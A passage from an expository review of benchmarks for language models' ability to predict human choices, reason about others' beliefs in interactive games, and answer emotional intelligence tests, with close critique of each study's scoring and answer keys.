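Answering directly can also be the right choice. Of the 1,000 questions in the sample, 575 were classed as ambiguous, and few users would want an assistant to question more than half of their requests. The assistant could instead say which film it assumed the user meant, and answer. A clarifying question is most useful when several goals are still likely, they call for different actions, and a wrong guess would have serious consequences. A good test would therefore include requests where asking is a mistake, and would score how the model uses the reply when it does ask. Adapting to a partner over a whole conversation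 is a further skill.

### Why real behaviour makes a better answer key

Every test that uses invented stories depends on someone's opinion about what the characters would do. In SimpleToM, three annotators agreed that Mary would pay, which is hard to dispute. The answer is less clear in other cases, such as altered stories like Ullman's, which many adults also get wrong.

Researchers can avoid this problem by asking a model to predict what real people did in an experiment or survey. If the data were held out of the model's training, it cannot simply remember the answer. Real data also show how much people disagree. If 70% of participants chose one option and 30% the other, the data include both, whereas someone writing a test story would have to mark one of them wrong.

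A disadvantage of testing models on behaviour prediction is that a model may do well without inferring what anyone thinks or wants. For example, people tend to repeat their last choice, and a model can learn this pattern without learning the reasons for it.

### Centaur

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest attempt to predict individual choices. Binz and colleagues wrote out 160 psychological experiments as text, including the instructions, each participant's choices and what followed each one. The data set, Psych-101, contains more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. Most of the experiments study learning and decision-making, for example by having participants choose repeatedly between two slot machines. Binz and colleagues then trained Meta's Llama 3.1 70B to predict the choices, and named the resulting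 model Centaur.

The test used the 10% of participants kept back for this purpose. For each of their choices, Centaur was given a record of everything the person had done so far and assigned a probability to each option. The score is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice, so lower is better. Centaur scored 0.44, the original Llama 0.58 and a set of specialised cognitive models 0.56. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of about 64%, 56% and 57%. Centaur beat the cognitive models in all but one of the experiments where the two were compared.

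Centaur also did better than Llama on experiments that were not in its training data, including one on logical reasoning. In the experiment closest to psychological reasoning, participants predicted how either another person or an artificial agent would play four economic games. Like the human participants, Centaur predicted people well (64% correct) and the artificial agent poorly (35%).

Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) question what these results mean in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, distinguishing between predicting someone's next choice and producing a realistic series of choices. Suppose one slot machine pays out 80% of the time and another 20%, and the payout rates swap after fifty rounds. A model that always predicts a repeat of the last choice will be right most of the time, because people rarely switch. But if that model plays the game, it will never switch machines.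 When Centaur played, it adapted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs not at all.

Binz and colleagues also had Centaur play a game called the horizon task by itself. It earned about as much as people did and explored to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues tested the same game and found that, unlike people, Centaur did not change its strategy according to how many choices it had left. Similar earnings can therefore come from different behaviour. Namazova and colleagues also note that researchers usually fit cognitive models to each participant separately, whereas Binz and colleagues fitted one set of values for everyone, which put those models at a disadvantage.

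Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, removed the instructions from the four tasks that Centaur predicted best, or replaced them with an order to always choose the letter J. Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four. When they deleted everything except the sequence of past choices, it still beat them on two. They conclude that Centaur relies on superficial patterns rather than a real understanding of the instructions.

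The test with only past choices is the most convincing, because Centaur could use only the patterns in those choices. The false instruction is weaker evidence, because the record that followed showed people choosing other letters, and a good forecaster would also have ignored the instruction. Centaur also did better with the original text than with any altered version, so it made some use of the context.

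Other critics doubt that Centaur is a good model of the mind, however well it predicts. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues found that its short-term memory and reaction times were very different from people's, according to University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. The cognitive scientist Gary Lupyan told The New York Times (2025) that the goal of his field is understanding rather than prediction. Binz agreed that Centaur does not yet provide a new theory, but hopes it can serve as a benchmark for theories. It seems useful for that purpose, since it shows that people's choices contain regularities that the specialised models miss.

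### Predicting a group and predicting a person

Centaur predicts a person's next choice from that person's earlier ones. Many other studies test only whether a model can predict how a group will respond. If 70% of a group will vote yes, a model that predicts 70% is exactly right about the group. But if it has no other information about the members, the best it can do is predict yes for each of them, which will be right for 70%.

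Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, test predictions about groups. They combined 20 data sets on topics such as moral dilemmas, economic choices and political opinions, with participants from more than 130 countries. The model reads a description of a group and a multiple-choice question, and estimates what percentage of the group chose each option. The basic scoring formula is

S = 100 × (1 − distance between prediction and reality / distance between equal guessing and reality)

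The distance is half the sum of the differences between the percentages. Suppose 80% of people would divert a runaway train and 20% would do nothing. Equal guessing (50% each) is 30 points from the actual split. A model that predicts 62% would divert it is 18 points away, so it scores 100 × (1 − 18/30) = 40. Hu and colleagues instead divide by the average distance of equal guessing across the whole data set, which avoids dividing by zero when people are evenly split.

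The best of 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. Most scored below 20, and ten did worse than they would have by treating every answer as equally likely. Letting Claude reason at length before answering did not help (39.5). Further training to follow instructions improved predictions on questions where people mostly agree but worsened them where people are divided. Models were least accurate for groups defined by religion or ideology. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to what current ones can do.

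More suitable training data can improve a model's predictions of human behaviour. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, fine-tuned a fairly small model on 2.9 million individual responses from 210 experiments. On studies left out of its training data, its predictions matched the distribution of people's answers 26% better than before fine-tuning, and 13% better than GPT-4o's did.

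To predict an individual, a model needs information about that individual. *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction* describes a study in which researchers interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each and based a simulated person on each interview. The simulations reproduced people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. If someone gave the same answer 80% of the time, a simulation at this level would match 68% of their answers. This scoring is sensible because no model can be expected to predict people's answers better than they can repeat them.

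### Predicting the results of experiments

Experiments usually measure how much a treatment changes people's behaviour on average. In *Can large language models help predict results*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 predicted these effects well in one large study of emotions, gender and social perceptions. Its forecasts correlated .89 with the real effects, compared with .87 for the combined forecasts of 119 experts and .07 for GPT-3.5.

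Other early results were more mixed. In a study summarised in *The AI interviewer*, GPT-4 played the participants in 154 psychology experiments and reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, in which the effect of one factor depends on another. GPT-4 also predicted the outcomes of field experiments in economics with about 78% accuracy, but *Simulating Public Opinion* notes that it did worse on studies about gender or conducted outside Western countries.

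Simulated participants can give realistic answers and still be useless for estimating the effect of a treatment. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) makes this objection in its title. Suppose a leaflet raises support for a policy from 50% to 55%, while a simulation gives 52% both with and without it. Each simulated figure is within three points of the real one, but the simulation shows no effect from the leaflet.

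Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, asked newer models to predict the treatment effects themselves. Vivalt gave the models plans that researchers had published before running their experiments. The test used only studies whose results came out after the models' training data ended, and web search was switched off. The models were therefore much less likely to have seen the results than in a test based on published findings. The main sample has 1,459 questions from 36 papers.

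GPT-6 Astra answered the 862 questions from papers released since May 2026. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, equivalent to less than one point on an IQ scale. Using the average effect from the other papers as the forecast gave a median error of 0.082. The mean squared error, which gives more weight to large errors, was 0.021 for GPT-6 Astra, 0.030 for the older GPT-5.1 and 0.040 for a forecast of no treatment effect. The models also estimated their own uncertainty fairly well, since the effects for which they gave wider ranges were harder to predict.

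These forecasts are accurate and could help governments choose between untested policies, but they are less informative about psychological reasoning. Most of the effects were small, so a forecaster who predicted small effects would rarely be far wrong. A model trained on reports of hundreds of earlier trials may also predict the usual result without inferring why people respond as they do.

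## Tests in which the model must act on what others think

A model doesn't interact with the people it reasons about when it forecasts an experiment or answers questions about Sally. Someone else has decided which belief matters, and nothing the model does changes what happens next. With a real partner, the model has to notice for itself that the partner's beliefs matter, choose its own action based on them, and adjust when the partner reacts. Even the behaviour questions in SimpleToM don't test this, because they are about a character in a story.

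### Predicting a move and responding to it

In *Position*, presented at the ICML conference in 2025, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) distinguish two kinds of theory of mind. Literal theory of mind is the ability to predict another agent's behaviour, and functional theory of mind is the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to that agent during an interaction. In people, literal ability is a fair guide to functional ability, since someone who expects an opponent to play Rock will play Paper. Riemer and colleagues argue that the same may not hold for language models, which often reason inconsistently from one question to the next. They call most theory-of-mind benchmarks "broken" because these measure only the literal kind.

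In their main experiment, a model plays 100 rounds of Rock, Paper, Scissors against a partner that always makes the same move. A win earns 1 point, a draw 0 and a loss −1. The measure of functional theory of mind is regret, which is the number of points the model misses by not playing perfectly:

regret = sum over all rounds of (points for the best move − points for the model's move)

Suppose the partner has played Rock twenty times and the model correctly predicts Rock again. Its regret for round 21 depends on what it plays:

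| Model's move | Result against Rock | Points | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | Win | 1 | 0 |
| Rock | Draw | 0 | 1 |
| Scissors | Loss | −1 | 2 |

A player who chooses at random has an average regret of 1 per round. The next table compares several language models with a simple program that learns from the results of earlier rounds.

| Player | Correct predictions | Regret per round if it acted on its predictions | Actual regret per round |
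|---|---|---|---|
| Simple program | 97.4% | 0.039 | 0.083 |
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.048 | 0.971 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.119 | 0.857 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.050 | 0.542 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 32B | 63.7% | 0.544 | 0.074 |

Llama 2 70B almost always predicted its partner's next move but played little better than chance. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls this pattern the "knowing-doing gap". DeepSeek-R1 Distill, a small reasoning model, played almost perfectly but predicted badly, so neither ability guarantees the other. It was also less reliable against partners whose moves depended on its own, with a regret of 0.906 against one such partner in Rock, Paper, Scissors.

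Riemer and colleagues reject one possible defence of the older models, that mixing the three moves evenly is the standard game-theoretic strategy because no opponent can exploit it. They argue that this strategy protects against the worst possible opponent and ignores the actual one. Their argument is convincing when the partner has played Rock twenty times in a row.

### Decrypto

*Decrypto* is a board game about sending secret messages in public. Lupu, Willi and Foerster (2025), in *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind*, turned it into a test with three players. Alice and Bob are a team, and Eve tries to intercept their messages. Each turn works as follows:

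1. Alice and Bob can see four numbered keywords, such as *star*, *jazz*, *thunder* and *plane*, which stay the same for the whole game. Eve can't see them.
2. Alice alone receives a secret code of three different digits, such as 2-3-4.
3. She gives a public hint for each digit. For *jazz*, *thunder* and *plane*, she might say "bass", "Zeus" and "takeoff".
4. Bob and Eve guess the code independently.
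5. Everyone then sees the code and both guesses, so Eve learns that "Zeus" referred to keyword 3.

Eve wins if she guesses two codes or if Bob gets two wrong. Alice and Bob win if they survive eight turns. Hints become riskier as the game goes on because Eve can learn from the earlier ones. If the earlier hints for keyword 3 were "lightning" and "Zeus", Eve can guess that a hint about storms refers to keyword 3, even though she has never seen the keyword itself, *thunder*. Alice therefore needs hints that Bob will understand and Eve won't, and Bob should remember that Alice is avoiding the obvious ones.

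Lupu and colleagues compared language models with two older programs, GloVe and Word2Vec, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that words with similar uses have similar numbers. Teams of these programs did better than teams of GPT-4o, Llama or DeepSeek-R1 Distill. But the programs shared a strategy and associated words in similar ways, so this is weaker evidence against the language models than it seems. The programs did much worse with human partners.

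To test this, the researchers recorded ten games in which human teams played against Llama 3.1-70B as Eve. They then kept the human Alice's hints and replaced the human Bob.

| Bob | Games won | Average length (maximum 8 turns) |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 40% | 6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 16.7% | 6.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.7% | 5.5 |
| GPT-4o | 3.3% | 5.2 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 3.3% | 4.7 |
| GloVe | 0% | 3.1 |
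| Word2Vec | 0% | 2.7 |

Ten games is a small sample, and the human Alice had chosen her hints for a human Bob. Still, the ranking shows why the choice of partner matters, since a program that does very well with a near-copy of itself may be useless to any other partner.

### Three abilities inside the game

Lupu and colleagues also used the game to test three parts of theory of mind separately. The first two tests adapt the task in which children find unexpected contents in a familiar container. Eve first guesses the four keywords. The researchers then reveal the real ones and ask her one of two questions, using a separate conversation for each question.

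- **Representational change:** What did you think the keywords were before you saw them?
- **False belief:** What would a second interceptor, who has not seen the keywords, think they are?
- **Perspective taking:** In this test, Alice has to predict which code Eve will guess from her hints.

The first two tests each have a lenient and a strict scoring rule. Under the lenient rule, any answer other than the real keywords is correct, because Eve's original guess was wrong. Under the strict rule, the answer has to match that guess. Most models did well under the lenient rule, with Llama 3.1-70B slightly ahead of the newer reasoning models o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. No model scored above 10% under the strict rule.

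The difference was larger in perspective taking. Every model except Llama predicted that Eve would guess the code on nearly every turn, but she did so about 52% of the time. They even predicted this for the first turn, when Eve has no earlier hints and 24 codes are possible. Telling them that Eve did not know the keywords made no difference. If Alice expects Eve to guess the code, she should also choose different hints.

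Llama was less accurate than the other models at predicting Eve's exact guess, but this measure is misleading because a model that always predicts that Eve will guess correctly would be right about 52% of the time without taking into account what she knows.

The finding that reasoning models did worse than an older model is therefore based on small differences in two tests and a large one in the third. The 2026 conference abstract of *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* repeats this finding, but there seem to be no published results for newer models on the same three tests. Reasoning helps a great deal in several more recent tests, so the finding does not show that reasoning generally harms theory of mind.

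### Choosing the same word without communicating

A Schelling point is an option that people choose when they need to coordinate but can't communicate, because each expects the others to choose it. Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, built a game around this idea. Two copies of a model each receive a profession and the same four words, and they win if they choose the same word. For example, one is a tailor and the other a surgeon, and the words are *bicycle*, *scalpel*, *fabric* and *stitches*. The best choice depends on what the players know about each other:

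| What the players know | Expected choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Each knows the other's profession | Stitches | It suits both professions |
| The tailor knows about the surgeon, but not the reverse | Scalpel | The surgeon has no reason to think of tailoring, and the tailor knows this |
| Neither knows the other's profession | Bicycle | It favours neither profession |

The instructions also tell both players who knows what, so a good player only has to use this information.

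Gemini 3.1 Pro made the expected choice almost every time in the first two conditions. It had trouble with the third unless it was prompted to consider what the other player knew. Most of the other thirteen models succeeded in only 20% to 30% of games in the second condition, usually because the tailor did not account for what the surgeon didn't know. In the third condition, players tended to choose the word for their own profession, as if the other player shared it.

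Rocca and colleagues conclude that only frontier models can handle the game, but they tested just one, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The others were a lightweight version of Gemini and open models with at most 31 billion parameters. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the scenarios, which may have given it an advantage. Some of the expected answers are debatable. A player who knows nothing about the other might choose *stitches* because it is related to both *scalpel* and *fabric*. Nobody has yet tested what people do in this game, so it is hard to say whether *bicycle* is the obvious choice.

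### Knowing what you have missed

*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) tests whether a model can recognise its own ignorance as well as other people's. The model is a player in a room where characters move objects between containers, come in and leave. At the end of each scenario, one character has to name the contents of a container, and a correct answer earns that character's team a point. Before that, the model can either do nothing or lose half a point to tell someone something or ask someone a question.

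Suppose the model's teammate sees a ball go into a box and leaves the room. Another player then moves the ball to a bag and puts a banana in the box. If the teammate has to name the contents of the box, the model should tell them about the banana. If the teammate saw the swap, or if an opponent has to answer, the model should do nothing. In other scenarios, the model leaves the room while its teammate stays. If the model then has to say what a container holds, it should ask the teammate, because the contents may have changed.

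Ackerman tested 28 language models and ten people. When the models had to act without reasoning first, those older than GPT-5 did no better than chance on any task. Several newer ones matched people at judging what others knew or believed, but none did clearly better than chance at recognising their own ignorance. People did equally well on both. When the models could reason before acting, the best were almost perfect on every task. Reasoning helped most in stopping models from sharing information that their teammate already had or that would help an opponent.

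Adding more changes in what characters knew made the non-reasoning models less accurate, while adding irrelevant events had little effect. This suggests that these models were keeping track of what the characters knew.

The apparent deficit in self-knowledge is harder to interpret. The text describes the event that a teammate with a false belief missed, but it does not describe what happens after the model leaves the room, so the model has to consider events that may or may not have taken place. The model may therefore have trouble imagining events that the text leaves out, rather than thinking about itself. A scenario that leaves it equally uncertain whether a teammate missed something would help to separate these explanations.

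### Winning and understanding the opponent

*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared people and models in two repeated games. "Mentalization" is another word for theory of mind, which here means inferring what an opponent believes and intends in order to choose a move. In the inspection game, the participant plays an employee who either works or shirks, and a computer program plays an employer who either inspects or doesn't. Over 150 rounds, the program adapts to the employee and takes account of how its own choices influence the employee.

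In one version, the researchers had the models predict the employer's move before choosing their own.

| Model | Average payoff | Average payoff when predicting first | Accuracy of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 | Below chance |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 | At chance |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 | Above chance |
| GPT-5 | 26.6 | Not tested | Not tested |

GPT-5 and the version of GPT-4.1 that predicted first did about as well as the 67 human participants, and all the others did worse. Sohail and colleagues take the benefit of predicting first as evidence that the models reasoned better about their opponent. But Gemini's payoff rose by more than half even though its predictions were worse than guessing, so accurate prediction can't explain its improvement. Players who switched between working and shirking more often tended to earn more, so predicting first may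 have helped partly by making the models vary their choices.

The other game was Rock, Paper, Scissors against computer opponents that reasoned about the player at three depths. GPT-5 adjusted its depth of reasoning to each opponent and did better than the 184 human participants. However, unlike GPT-5, the participants had to choose each move within three seconds.

*Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) separates success from understanding more directly. In its hide-and-seek game, two players repeatedly choose between two options. The seeker wins a round if the choices match, and the hider wins if they differ. The model plays against programs whose exact beliefs and choice probabilities are available to the researchers, so they can score it on how much it wins, how well it predicts the opponent's next move, and how accurately it reports the opponent's beliefs.

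These three measures often disagreed. Xie and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on good moves from earlier games. Against an opponent that reasons about how the player learns, its average score as seeker over 50 rounds rose from −13.5 to +2.3. As hider, it improved from −14.4 to −1.2, though it still lost slightly more often than it won. Another version, which also learned to write out its strategy, improved in both roles too, but it predicted its opponent's moves poorly. Its mean squared error on recorded games was 0.131, much worse than the 0.052 it would have scored by always giving the opponent a 50% chance of each move.

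GPT-5.4 seemed to have a more specific weakness, in that it was poor at inferring its opponent's beliefs but good at using them once they were supplied. It could usually calculate the probability of the next move almost perfectly when given the opponent's exact rules, but when it had only the record of earlier rounds, its reports of the opponent's beliefs were less accurate than a constant guess. Supplying the correct beliefs raised the proportion of decisions on which it chose the best move from 66.7% to 96.3%, though that test covered only six matches. The older models in Riemer and colleagues' experiment had the opposite weakness, since they could predict a very simple partner but did not act on the prediction.

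### When memory or planning is the problem

One objection to interactive tests is that they measure too many things at once. A model might lose because it forgot an earlier round, misread the rules or planned badly, even if it understood its partner. The wording of the prompt can also affect the result. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) warns that apparently strategic play may come from habits that a particular prompt triggers, rather than from reasoning about the payoffs.

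Riemer and colleagues' own results partly support the objection. When they told Llama 3 70B exactly what its partner would play next, so that it no longer had to predict the partner, its regret in Rock, Paper, Scissors fell from 0.444 to 0.238 per round, still far above the simple program's 0.083. It fell to 0.103 when they also told the model to maximise its score and deleted the payoff table from the prompt. Some of the original regret must therefore have come from difficulty with a long and complicated prompt. The model still failed to adapt to its partner, but the original regret is weak evidence that it failed to understand the partner.

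Researchers can deal with this by changing only what the players know. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) does so with tasks in a simulated home. Several agents have to move objects or open cupboards, but each has private information, can enter only some of the rooms and can send few messages. Before accepting a task, the researchers' system gives every agent all the private information, and it rejects the task if they still fail. Without this check, 51% of the tasks would have been physically impossible even with full information.

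At the end of each accepted task, the researchers ask the agents what the others know, so that they can compare literal and functional theory of mind on the same tasks. On the hard set, seven models answered an average of 45% of these questions correctly but completed about 5% of the tasks in single attempts. None completed any hard task in all three attempts, but this is a stricter measure and can't be fairly compared with the 45%, which is an average over single attempts.

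On the standard set, however, there was no gap by the same measure, as the models completed about 19% of the tasks and answered about 19% of the questions correctly. Gemini Pro and Gemini Flash were better at doing the tasks than at answering the questions. The system had generated the hard set mostly from examples that language models had failed to complete, so low completion rates were expected there. The gap on the hard set is therefore partly due to how the researchers chose the tasks.

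The failures themselves are better evidence. Juneja and colleagues examined 40 and attributed 37 to poor coordination over who knew what. In one, an agent that knew which cabinet was right told its partners only after they had put the object on the wrong one. Planning might still be part of the problem, because agents with full information have less need to limit their messages. But theory of mind is supposed to help an agent share a crucial fact while its partners can still use it, and this agent failed to do so.

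### Conversations with human users

People mostly use language models for help and conversation, so it matters in practice whether better theory of mind makes a model better at helping and conversing with them. *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested four techniques that had raised scores on story-based benchmarks. Two use prompts to get the model either to anticipate what may happen and reflect on it or to take the other person's perspective. The other two train the model further, either on example answers or with rewards for good ones. The researchers adapted all four to conversation and applied them to GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, but could not use reward training on GPT-4o.

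The tasks fall into two groups. Goal-oriented tasks, such as mathematics, physics, coding and editing documents, have a measurable result. Success in experience-oriented tasks, such as emotional support, depends on how the user feels about the conversation. Simulated users took part in both groups.

None of the techniques produced a statistically significant improvement on the goal-oriented tasks. On ChatBench, which turns exam questions into conversations, GPT-4o scored 83.2% without any of them and 83.4% with the best one. All four techniques slightly lowered Llama's overall score, and training on example answers reduced its physics score by 6.6 percentage points. In emotional support, the prompts improved GPT-4o's ratings a little, while both kinds of training made Llama worse on safety and ethics.

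The researchers then recruited 100 people. Each person chose a problem they could relate to, such as a crisis at work, and discussed it over three rounds. In each round, they ranked anonymous replies from different versions of the same model. Gong and colleagues conclude that the gains were usually too subtle for people to notice.

The results on goal-oriented tasks are not strong evidence that theory of mind is useless there. If a model gets a physics question wrong because it doesn't know enough physics, understanding the user better won't help. A fairer test would use requests where the main risk is misjudging what the user wants or already knows. Both base models are also from 2024, and newer ones may respond differently to the same techniques. The study does establish that a higher score on stories was a poor guide to how useful these models were in conversation.

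## Emotional intelligence tests with an answer key

Questions about feelings are harder to mark than false-belief tasks, where the right answer follows from the story. Someone who misses a train may be annoyed, anxious or secretly relieved, and the question writer has to decide which answer is correct. Psychologists have argued about how to do this since the first ability tests of emotional intelligence, and researchers now give the same tests to language models.

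### Who decides the right answer

One solution is to ask a large group the same questions and use its answers as the key. *QEPro*, an article about a French test for managers, describes giving full marks for the most common answer. Test makers can also give each answer a mark equal to the proportion of the group that chose it. Under both methods, people can lose marks for noticing something that most of the group missed.

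For this reason, the designers of the MSCEIT, a widely used ability test, recommended a scoring key based on experts' answers. If 81% of the experts chose an answer, it was worth 0.81 (Mayer, Caruso and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring emotional intelligence with the MSCEIT 2*).

*New Approaches to Measuring Emotional Intelligence* (MacCann, 2006) instead derived the answers to the Situational Test of Emotional Understanding (STEU) from the psychologist Ira Roseman's appraisal theory. In this theory, each emotion corresponds to a way of judging an event. Pride, for example, corresponds to judging that one has reached a goal through one's own actions.

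Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Personalization Trap*, reproduce a STEU item about Kevin, who has been in his job for a few years and learns out of the blue that he will be promoted. The options are pride, relief, joy, hope and guilt. The correct answer is joy, presumably because the story doesn't mention anything Kevin did to earn the promotion. Many people might still choose pride. Suppose 50% of a group of students choose pride and 40% joy, while 30% of a panel of experts choose pride and 65% joy:

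| Scoring rule | Mark for "pride" | Mark for "joy" |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer among students | 1 | 0 |
| Proportion of students | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Proportion of experts | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Appraisal theory | 0 | 1 |

The percentages are invented, but they show how a model could gain or lose a mark for the same answer.

MacCann also wrote the Situational Test of Emotion Management (STEM), in which people choose the most effective action for someone who is upset. In an item of this type, Dana is angry because her manager criticised her report in front of the team. She could say nothing, ask for a private talk later, object on the spot, or complain to a friend that evening. *What Is the Ability Emotional Intelligence Test (MSCEIT) Good for?* points out that suppressing anger at a boss may protect the relationship but not the person's self-esteem. A panel of managers might therefore prefer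 silence and a panel of therapists the private talk. Neither panel would be wrong, because Dana's goal isn't specified. MacCann developed two answer keys for the STEM, one based on coping research and the other on the judgements of experts, including therapists and life coaches.

The choice of key may matter less over a whole test. *The Role of Intelligence Quotient and Emotional Intelligence in Cognitive Control Processes* reports that MSCEIT scores based on experts' answers correlate above .90 with scores based on a general sample's answers. The key matters more for a model that already gets most items right, because a few disputed items then make up most of its errors.

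Mayer and colleagues tried to remove disputed items from the MSCEIT 2, the 2025 revision of the test. Eight psychologists marked every option using manuals that summarised the research, discussed their disagreements and dropped six of the 159 items. Mayer and colleagues call this "veridical" scoring and consider it closer to how established intelligence tests work. It should make the key more trustworthy, but dropping disputed items may also remove some of the hardest ones.

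### Six models and five tests

The best-known comparison of models and people is *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025). In December 2024 and January 2025, the researchers gave five tests to six models, ten times each. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for people.

| Test | Task | Basis of the key | Models | People |
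|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEU | Choose the emotion someone most likely feels, or its cause | Appraisal theory | 78% | 60% |
| STEM | Choose the most effective action for someone who is upset | Experts | 78% | 52% |
| GEMOK-Blends | Name the two emotions in a longer story | Theory and data on the signs of each emotion | 85% | 67% |
| GECo Regulation | Choose the two thoughts you would have in a difficult situation at work | Research on helpful and harmful ways of thinking | 86% | 56% |
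| GECo Management | Choose what you would do about an upset colleague or client | Theory of conflict management | 75% | 45% |

Average scores were 84% for ChatGPT-o1 and DeepSeek V3, 82% for Copilot 365, 79% for ChatGPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and 76% for Gemini 1.5 Flash. All six beat the human average on every test. Items that people found easy also tended to be easy for the models (r = .46), which Schlegel and colleagues take as a sign that people and models may use the same cues in the text.

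The human averages come from the tests' original validation studies. The participants were Australian undergraduates for the STEU and STEM, online workers for GEMOK-Blends, and students and university staff for the two GECo tests. The comparison is therefore with several separate groups, some tested more than fifteen years earlier, rather than with a representative sample of adults.

In the second part of the study, new participants from the UK and the US also took the original tests. They averaged 62%, but took shortened versions of the STEU and STEM. On the three tests they took in full, they averaged 59%, compared with 82% for the models. The gap between people and models is therefore slightly smaller with these newer participants than with the earlier ones.

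The wording of the GECo tests is a bigger problem for the comparison, because people have to say what they themselves would think or do. An honest person may admit to an unhelpful thought, such as that the boss is always unfair, while a model can simply pick the healthy one. The models led by 30 points on both GECo tests and by 18 to 26 points on the others, so people's honesty may explain some of the lead. On GECo Regulation, guessing would also score 50% on average, only slightly below the 56% that people scored.

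### Items written by ChatGPT-4

Schlegel and colleagues then told ChatGPT-4 the correct answers to the items it had got wrong and had it write a new version of each test, including the answers. To check whether it had just reworded the old items, they asked 434 people to rate how similar the new scenarios were to the originals. For 88% of the 105 new scenarios, no original scored 5 or more out of 7 for similarity.

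Another 467 people took part in five studies, one per test. Each person took the original and the new version of one test, along with a vocabulary test and another test of emotional intelligence. Average scores were statistically equivalent, at 62% on the originals and 63% on the new versions.

This average conceals large differences between the tests:

| Test | Original | ChatGPT-4's version |
|---|---|---|
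| STEM (short form) | 69% | 93% |
| STEU (short form) | 63% | 62% |
| GEMOK-Blends | 68% | 47% |
| GECo Regulation | 54% | 65% |
| GECo Management | 54% | 49% |

ChatGPT-4's version of the STEM was so easy that it hardly distinguished between test-takers, while its version of GEMOK-Blends was much too hard. These errors largely cancelled out in the average difficulty.

People who did well on an original test also tended to do well on the new version. The correlation averaged .46 (a separate result from the .46 for item difficulty above) and ranged from .27 for GEMOK-Blends to .74 for GECo Regulation. The short tests were not very reliable, which limits how high these correlations can be.

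The study could not establish equivalence for any other property:

- **Clarity and realism:** People rated the new items slightly higher on both, though the difference in clarity could be due to chance.
- **Variety:** People sorted the original scenarios into 6.9 groups on average and the new ones into 6.4, so the new ones were a little more alike.
- **Internal consistency:** Answers to different items in the same test agreed slightly more in the new versions.
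- **Links with other tests:** The originals correlated .24 with vocabulary and .32 with the second emotional intelligence test, compared with .14 and .24 for the new versions.

All these differences were small. The researchers could neither show a difference in consistency or in links with other tests, nor rule out one that mattered. They conclude that ChatGPT-4 is useful for drafting test items but cannot replace trials with people. The results also suggest that it had a good deal of knowledge about emotions, since many of the people who scored well under its answer keys also scored well on the original tests.

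### Rating several emotions at once

Two tests from 2023 replaced the single right answer with a set of ratings. *Emotional Intelligence of Large Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced SECEU, a test of 40 short scenarios. In one, a model aeroplane falls from the sky a minute after take-off, and its maker spots a part she could improve. The respondent divides ten points among *expectant*, *excited*, *joyful* and *frustrated*. The answer key is the average of 541 students' answers, which for this item was 3.56, 3.09, 1.78 and 1.57.

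The raw score is the distance between the respondent's ratings and the key, so lower is better. Wang and colleagues converted it to a scale on which the average person scores 100, as on an IQ test. GPT-4 scored 117, higher than 89% of the students. But Babbage and Curie, two weak early models, scored 100 and 102, which is hard to believe.

Averaging probably contributes to this problem. When people disagree, their average spreads the points fairly evenly across all four emotions, so an answer that does the same comes close to it. Someone who gave every emotion 2.5 points would be 1.69 away from the key on the aeroplane item and 1.12 away on the other sample item that Wang and colleagues print. Both distances are smaller than the average student's (2.79) and GPT-4's (1.89) over the whole test, so giving every emotion the same score works well on at least these two items.

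Paech (2023) tried to fix this with *EQ-Bench*, whose first version has 60 questions about tense dialogues written by GPT-4. Paech chose emotions that differ more clearly, including some that are obviously wrong, and personally set the answer key. The model rates each emotion from 0 to 10, and the ratings don't have to add up to a fixed total.

Suppose Tom forgets to collect his sister Ana from the airport, and she tells him coldly that it's fine, she took a taxi. With an invented key and invented ratings, the calculation is:

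| Ana's emotion | Model's rating | Rescaled to total 10 | Key | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annoyed | 8 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Hurt | 4 | 2.5 | 4 | 1.5 |
| Relieved | 4 | 2.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Amused | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

score = 10 − sum of differences = 10 − 3 = 7

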